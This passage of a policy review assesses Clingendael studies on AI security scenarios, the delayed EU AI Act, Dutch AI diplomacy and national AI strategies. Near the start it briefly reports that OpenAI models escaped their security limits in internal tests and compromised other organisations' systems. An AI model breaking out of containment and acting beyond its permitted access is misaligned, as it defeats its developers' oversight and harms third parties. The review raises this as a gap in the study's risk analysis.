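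The paper leaves out general AI because experts disagree strongly about when it will arrive, and that debate could have taken over a short workshop. But foresight is meant for uncertain developments that would matter a great deal. By the paper's own account, AI timelines seem to be speeding up, and its scenarios run to about 2030.

The exclusion also helps to explain why people cause nearly all the harm in these scenarios, with terrorists, governments and companies using AI as a tool. One of the ten findings begins, "The real risk is not AI itself". In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their security limits during internal tests and compromised other organisations' systems. After these incidents Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked the government whether Dutch security law can deal with a danger that comes from an AI system's own behaviour, with no hostile person behind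 it. Nicolaï pointed out that in December 2024 the Dutch intelligence services and the counterterrorism coordinator had judged there was a "very small" chance that AI able to take control of people would affect national security.

Systems that break out of a test are a long way from systems that take control of people, and they need not be general AI as the study defines it. It therefore matters that none of the study's three stories includes an agent that acts against its developer's wishes, even though agents were within its scope and their unpredictability is among its ten findings.

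### Seven recommendations

The authors address their advice to both the Netherlands and the EU.

1. **License autonomous machines with military uses.** Advanced drones and humanoid robots should need a licence and registration, with software that keeps drones out of forbidden areas. The authors point to a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia in August 2025 as proof that consumer technology can become a weapon.
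2. **Audit software updates.** Independent inspectors should certify updates for any machine that can move by itself, because a malicious update could take over thousands at once.
3. **Protect the information environment.** Governments should teach media literacy, set up rapid alerts for disinformation and enforce EU law on online platforms and AI despite American pressure.
4. **Prevent algorithmic harm.** In health care, justice and welfare, people should stay in charge wherever nobody can guarantee that a system is fair. The authors cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a biased risk model operated without effective oversight.
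5. **Give people a right to human service.** This would cover shops, courts and managers in large warehouses, since the AI Act applies to only part of an increasingly automated society.
6. **Invest in strategic industries.** The Netherlands should raise research and development spending from 2.23 per cent of GDP in 2023 to at least 3 per cent, make good use of the planned AI computing centre in Groningen and encourage pension funds to invest in European technology.
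7. **Appoint a coordinating digital minister.** The minister would work under the prime minister's office with one or two officials from every other ministry, keep watch on future risks and could publish a yearly update on computing capacity, skills and safety incidents.

The paper derives these proposals from the scenarios but doesn't test each one against all three. Audited updates would help against tampered tools in the first scenario and against remote control by a supplier in the third. Licensing would help mainly in the first, and only to a limited extent, because terrorists won't apply for a licence.

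Two other proposals are weaker. The paper gives machine learning itself as a case where nobody can guarantee fairness, which would seem to rule out the automated hospital triage it presents as a success. A right to a human cashier may be good social policy, but the paper connects it to national security only through a brief mention of social exclusion.

They call investment "the best possible defence" in every scenario. Investment is a good way to reduce dependence, but a stronger chip industry would not have stopped the drones in Rotterdam. It is also by far the most expensive proposal. Closing the gap to 3 per cent would take more than €8 billion a year in public and private money at the Dutch economy's current size.

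### The AI Act's threshold and timetable

The report predicts that the AI Act's compute threshold will soon be useless, but a footnote weakens this prediction. It notes that the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can apply for an exemption by arguing that the model poses no such risk.

The threshold is therefore a first filter, and it will keep catching the most capable models as long as developers train them with ever more computing power. It can miss models that match last year's best with less computing power, and the Commission has to notice such a model before it can act. If the weights are open, the Commission may act too late, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The first scenario is most worrying in these cases.

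The report argued that the EU should keep to the Act's timetable and called for "strong opposition" to a pause, which the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, industry groups and the Swedish prime minister had all proposed in 2025. Sixteen days after its publication, the Commission proposed a package of changes that included delays. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before many of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply.

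Those rules cover stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU withdrew no rule already in force and added two banned practices to the original eight, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay goes against what the authors wanted for the high-risk rules, which matter most for their fourth recommendation, but the existing duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

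### A digital minister, but little money

The Netherlands has had a Minister for the Digital Economy and Sovereignty since 23 February 2026, when Willemijn Aerdts took office in the Jetten cabinet. The Dutch government's *Willemijn Aerdts* page lists AI and coordinating digitalisation among her duties. The post resembles the one Clingendael's researchers proposed but differs in rank and place in government. Aerdts is legally a state secretary, or junior minister, at Economic Affairs and Climate, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Willemijn Aerdts* profile. A minister under the prime minister's office could probably settle disputes between ministries more easily.

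In 2025 the Netherlands already had a state secretary for digitalisation at the Interior Ministry, who was also responsible for repairing gas extraction damage in Groningen and for relations with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. The new cabinet moved the digital portfolio and gave it more prominence. There is no evidence that the Clingendael report influenced these changes.

Money has been harder to find. The authors wanted AI policy anchored in the national digitalisation strategy, but van Trigt (2026) reports in *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen* that Aerdts told parliament in September 2026 that the strategy's ambitions had to be scaled back for lack of extra funds. The only funding figure in the cabinet's AI vision of 6 November is €120 million for a European AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. Laurens Dassen, leader of the opposition party Volt, called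 the vision a "toothless tiger", according to Gore-Langton. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reports that plans for computing power and the Groningen centre are due in early 2027.

The vision shares several aims with the Clingendael study, including less dependence on foreign companies, but other groups were asking for similar things. On the same day, the cabinet replied to two of them in its *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). One had drawn up a national AI plan, and the other had written a scenario in which Europe's AI strategy is too timid. The cabinet agreed with both that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future.

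## AI diplomacy: comparing countries and matching partners

In March 2026, Clingendael researchers proposed that European states offer "trusted AI partnerships" to countries that want an alternative to American and Chinese AI. These would be packages of technology, training and help with regulation. In April the researchers compared the AI strategies of the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore. They wrote both papers for the Foreign Ministry, which was preparing an international AI strategy. The strategy, published on 3 July 2026, shares the researchers' focus on a few strong Dutch sectors, but it names no partner countries and has no budget.

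### Matching strengths to needs

The partnership idea came from five briefs that Clingendael published between October 2023 and April 2025 on Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme. The programme grew from 87 projects in 2023 to 225 in 2024 (Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, *Harnessing the potential of Digital Global Gateway*, 2025), but its digital side lagged. In *Connecting the Dots* (2025), Gomes and Okano-Heijmans counted only six digital projects among the 46 flagships for 2025, all for hard infrastructure, such as a chip factory in Malaysia. Few EU countries can build on that scale alone, but Gomes and Okano-Heijmans argued that a smaller country could supply technology for farms, hospitals and schools.

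The researchers listed the sectors in which Dutch companies are strong, found out what a partner country needed, and looked for overlaps. The first brief from Clingendael named agricultural technology, financial technology, cybersecurity and data centres as Dutch strengths. The fifth added health technology, educational technology, semiconductors and logistics. The researchers studied six countries that the Dutch government already favoured for trade and aid, and all six wanted agricultural technology and cybersecurity.

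| Country | Other main needs that match Dutch strengths |
|---|---|
| Kenya | Fintech, data centres |
| Egypt | Fintech, edtech |
| Vietnam | Customs and logistics technology |
| Indonesia | Healthtech, edtech, semiconductors |
| South Africa | Healthtech, edtech, fintech |
| India | Healthtech, edtech, semiconductors |

In agritech, for example, Indonesia, South Africa and India face climate change and shifting populations, and Dutch companies know about precision farming, greenhouses and vertical farms. In *Digital Global Gateway matchmaking*, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2023) therefore suggest that the Netherlands offer these under the Global Gateway name. But other countries are already in the market. They report that Vietnam had developed precision farming and a supply of market data with Japanese partners.

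A match shows that a country could use a product, but not that it would buy a Dutch one. Indonesia often chooses Chinese network equipment because it is cheaper, though it acknowledges the security risk. South Africa sees almost no limits to digital cooperation with China, and India offers its own digital systems to other developing countries. Demand for cybersecurity and better farming is so common that it hardly helps a diplomat choose between partners. The method also favours what the Netherlands has to sell. Indonesia, South Africa and India did not list logistics as a special interest, but the authors advised raising it with them anyway because all three are trading hubs.

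### The case for trusted AI partnerships

Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes extended the method to AI in the March 2026 brief. They argue that American and Chinese models carry their makers' values, so countries that rely on them lose some control over their own future. Chinese rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". A July 2025 American executive order is meant to keep "woke" AI, including models that promote diversity and inclusion, out of the federal government.

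This is evidence of what the two governments want, but not of how the models behave. The researchers didn't compare answers from different models, and the American order covers what federal agencies use, not what companies export. The researchers also cite Washington's order to stop using Anthropic's models as evidence of its hostility to limits on AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. But if an American company can clash with its government over such limits, American models don't simply reflect official values.

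Dependence is a better argument, because it gives the supplier leverage regardless of its model's values. The brief also gives an example of such leverage, in which Washington tied health aid to long-term data-sharing agreements.

A partnership could combine six components, depending on what the partner needs.

| Component | What partners would get | Possible Dutch contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Talent and capacity building | Training, joint research, visas for students and engineers | AI research units in Delft and Amsterdam |
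| Governance, regulation and auditing | Help with AI rules and human rights assessments | The public register of algorithms that Dutch government bodies use |
| Sectoral applications | AI for farming, health care, education and cybersecurity | Companies in these sectors |
| AI infrastructure | Help in securing chips, computing power and energy | Data centres, networks and cables |
| Critical resources | More modern mining, while Europe gets more varied supplies of raw materials | Investment and technology |
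| Human-centred approach | Transparent systems that don't tie users to one supplier | Support for open-source software |

What European states offer would depend on how technologically advanced the partner is. With advanced countries, they would develop technology jointly and agree on a shared approach to governance. They would offer developing countries alternatives to the dominant models and help with governing and auditing AI.

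The brief lists India and Brazil twice, first with Indonesia and South Africa as countries that need adaptable tools, and later with Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada as tech-advanced partners. A large country can be both, but the brief doesn't explain which offer a Dutch embassy in Delhi should make first. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans had been clearer in 2025, when they advised approaching India more as an equal. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, took a broadly similar approach at an AI summit in February 2026, when he offered India a technology partnership involving companies such as ASML, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

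The brief sets out six steps for European governments:

1. Identify their own technological niches.
2. Select partner countries.
3. Assess those countries' needs.
4. Map competing offers from other countries.
5. Pair strengths with needs.
6. Keep the strategy up to date.

The paper tries out the first three and the fifth for the Netherlands but leaves out the map of competing offers. This is a serious gap, because earlier work by the same authors had found that Chinese prices were a major obstacle in Indonesia.

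The data on needs come from the earlier briefs, which were about digital technology in general. A country that wants better farm equipment or trained security staff may not want AI, and by the paper's own account, some of the Dutch sectors have not widely adopted it. In edtech, however, 72 per cent of the Dutch companies in a 2024 industry report said they used AI in their products. The findings on Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam date from 2023. A new survey should cover AI directly, including how well current models handle local languages.

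Global Gateway could give AI partnerships a European label and perhaps money, but the researchers' own findings count against their description of it as a "ready-made platform". In early 2025 no Dutch healthtech company was taking part in its health or digital projects. Philips sat on its business advisory group but had not joined any announced project, and officials in partner countries knew little about the programme. Bilal, Teevan and Tilmes, in *Financing inclusive digital transformation under the EU Global Gateway*, also found that the EU had struggled to raise sizeable digital investments through it.

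Some of the proposed partners, such as Egypt and Vietnam, are also not democracies, although the partnerships are meant to promote democratic values. Clingendael's *Digital Global Gateway How can we help* (2023) warned that meeting local needs in such countries could be "a difficult balancing act". A system that improves public services can also help a government watch its citizens. The March brief sets no conditions for such cases. Partnerships of this kind may become more common, because the cabinet now wants closer ties across the Global South even where values don't fully align, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch cabinet embraces more pragmatic foreign policy towards Global South* (2026).

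### Open models made in China

Open models are central to the proposal because partner countries can adapt them to their own needs. The brief recommends promoting open-source and European models and gives the French company Mistral as an example. However, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so a country trying to escape American and Chinese dominance would have to choose a weaker one.

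Whether this defeats the proposal depends on what the country wants to avoid. A Chinese open-weight model would largely free it from a supplier's control. A Kenyan hospital with enough computing power, for example, could run the model on its own servers, train it further on local data and keep using it if the maker withdrew it. The model is less suitable if the country is worried about Chinese values, because users can retrain it to change its answers but can't inspect all the data it learned from and may miss a built-in bias.

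But Kenya doesn't need Europe's help to download Kimi. European countries could more usefully offer to test such models for bias and hidden flaws, adapt them to farming or medicine, and host them in data centres the partner trusts. This would suit the governance and sectoral parts of Clingendael's plan, but Europe would be improving Chinese models rather than replacing them. A later Dutch government text gives this approach some support, because it attributes much of an AI system's ability to the technical infrastructure around the model. It also describes the future role of open models as uncertain.

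### Four national strategies

For the April comparison, Heijmans and colleagues chose countries with strong AI policies or a leading position in a field such as AI safety. They scored each country on four axes: research into AI safety and auditing; responsible use, including privacy and sovereignty; efforts to attract investment; and work towards international agreement.

The United Kingdom seeks investment and regulates lightly. It planned to spend £2 billion on AI infrastructure and signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, while a bill to create an AI regulator stalled. Its AI Security Institute studies how to keep advanced systems under control and has built Inspect, a platform outsiders can use to test models. The authors see risks to privacy and sovereignty, and a retreat from international cooperation after the UK refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

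Denmark concentrates on the public sector, where it wants AI to save at least 50 million working hours a year by 2035. It is also releasing texts from its parliament, royal library and national archives so that developers can train models on Danish language and norms. Heijmans and colleagues find that Denmark does less for private companies and has a limited international presence, although it was the first country to send an ambassador to Silicon Valley.

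France spreads its money over many promising ideas. It invested about €1.5 billion in AI research between 2018 and 2022 and is home to the AI company Mistral. The paper describes France's strategy as the most evenly balanced but criticises the lack of central governance. Three ministries carry out the strategy, and the French AI safety institute mainly coordinates existing agencies.

Singapore has picked four sectors: manufacturing, finance, transport and logistics, and biomedical science. Its AI Verify Foundation provides tools for testing AI systems, and a conference there in 2025 produced an international list of research priorities for AI safety. The authors' main reservation is that Singapore relies heavily on private initiatives with government support.

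The report shows the scores as spiderweb diagrams but gives no rule for awarding them. They are judgements based on the case studies, other desk research and meetings with experts and "national representatives". If those representatives were officials of the four governments, they had an interest in a good score. One axis also combines privacy with sovereignty, although a country can protect personal data strictly while renting most of its computing power from foreign companies. Simple published criteria, such as the number of models a safety institute has tested, would have let readers check the scores.

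The paper acknowledges that most of the policies are too new to evaluate. Denmark's figure for hours saved, for example, is still a target. The comparison is a useful catalogue of what other governments are trying, but it can't show which approach works.

### Singapore as a model, and the advice on niches

Heijmans and colleagues find Singapore's approach the most relevant because Singapore, like the Netherlands, has limited resources and emphasises safe and ethical AI. The two countries' sectors are also similar, with Dutch companies strong in logistics, high-tech manufacturing, fintech and health. Harry Verweij, the Dutch ambassador for AI, held meetings in Singapore four weeks after the report appeared, according to Netherlands and You's *Visit by Ambassador-at-Large for AI, H.E. Harry Verweij* (2026).

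But Singapore writes its own AI laws and runs most of its AI governance through one ministry, while the Netherlands has to apply EU law and has several ministries working on AI. Denmark is closer to the Netherlands in these respects, and it is also building models in its own language. The Dutch equivalent is GPT-NL, a public Dutch-language model from the research organisations TNO and SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. GPT-NL launched in February 2026 with a pilot in government agencies, and private organisations were due to get access in the second half of the year. The Netherlands can learn more from Singapore about choosing sectors and building test tools, and more from Denmark about language data and AI in public services.

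The report recommends investing in niches where Dutch firms lead and own valuable data. It says research should focus on preventing risks, including biased data and loss of human control, from large language models and from systems with both civilian and military uses. It warns against the "gargantuan generalised investments" of the AI race, which the public might never earn back if AI turns out to be a bubble.

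This is sensible advice about training the largest models, where the Netherlands could not match American or Chinese spending. The comparison does little to support it, though, because the paper describes all four countries as relatively heavy investors and includes none that invested little.

The case for niches comes mostly from Dutch studies of the AI industry, though the investments proposed in one of them are larger than the word "niche" suggests. Invest-NL, a state-backed investment fund, wants investments of more than €100 million each in companies that make hardware and foundation models, according to NOM's *Netherlands should bet on next-gen and energy-efficient AI*. Niche products may also run on a foreign general-purpose model and so earn money without reducing the country's dependence on foreign AI.

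The advice also fits poorly with the scenario study's call for much higher research spending, which Heijmans and Gomes had helped write five months earlier. The two are compatible if the extra money goes to niches, but the April report doesn't discuss this. The cabinet's AI vision came with so little money that overspending is not an immediate danger.

### The Dutch strategy of July 2026

The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* covers foreign policy, adding to a 2019 action plan to make the Dutch AI sector more competitive and a 2024 vision on the responsible use of generative AI. Its three goals are stronger competitiveness, more sovereignty over AI, and safe and responsible use. The strategy carries out a parliamentary motion of May 2024, according to the cover letter by Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026), *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*. Verweij,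 now the country's first special envoy on AI, is working to implement it, according to the Dutch government's *Why Netherlands appointed special envoy AI*.

Like Clingendael's work, the strategy favours concentrating on strong sectors. Its export priorities include agriculture and food, logistics, chips and machinery, health, water technology and defence. Of the four sectors most in demand among Clingendael's six countries, only agriculture and health are on this list. The strategy treats cybersecurity mainly as a security issue and leaves out edtech. The ministers seem to have started from what Dutch companies sell and given less attention to what partners want.

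The cabinet has gone further on risk prevention than the April report, which recommended research but no new institution. In its strategy, the cabinet commits to seeking ties with an international network for testing advanced AI and to exploring whether to set up a Dutch AI safety institute. By September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed such an institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026).

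The strategy reflects much less of the March brief. It doesn't mention Global Gateway. It promises partnerships with countries that hold key positions in the AI supply chain and with like-minded "middle powers", which resembles Clingendael's proposed offer to tech-advanced countries. The ministers also want countries with little AI capacity to benefit from the technology, and they support training on AI standards, but they propose nothing like Clingendael's six-part package.

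Clingendael's researchers and the ministers also differ on foreign models. The researchers want to offer the world an alternative to them. The ministers support open and European language models too, but they also want to secure access to the most advanced models, which Europe doesn't make. They consider full independence neither achievable nor desirable. Their position is more realistic in 2026, when a country needs good AI to defend itself against AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also makes Clingendael's offer less convincing, because the Netherlands would be promising Indonesia or Kenya a degree of independence that it doesn't have itself.

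It is unclear whether the two papers influenced the strategy. The ministers don't cite Clingendael, but they do cite the AIV, the government's advisory council on international affairs. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs had earlier said that the AIV's advice would guide the strategy. The cabinet will report on progress to parliament every two years, but without named partners or measurable targets, members will struggle to judge whether the partnerships have succeeded.
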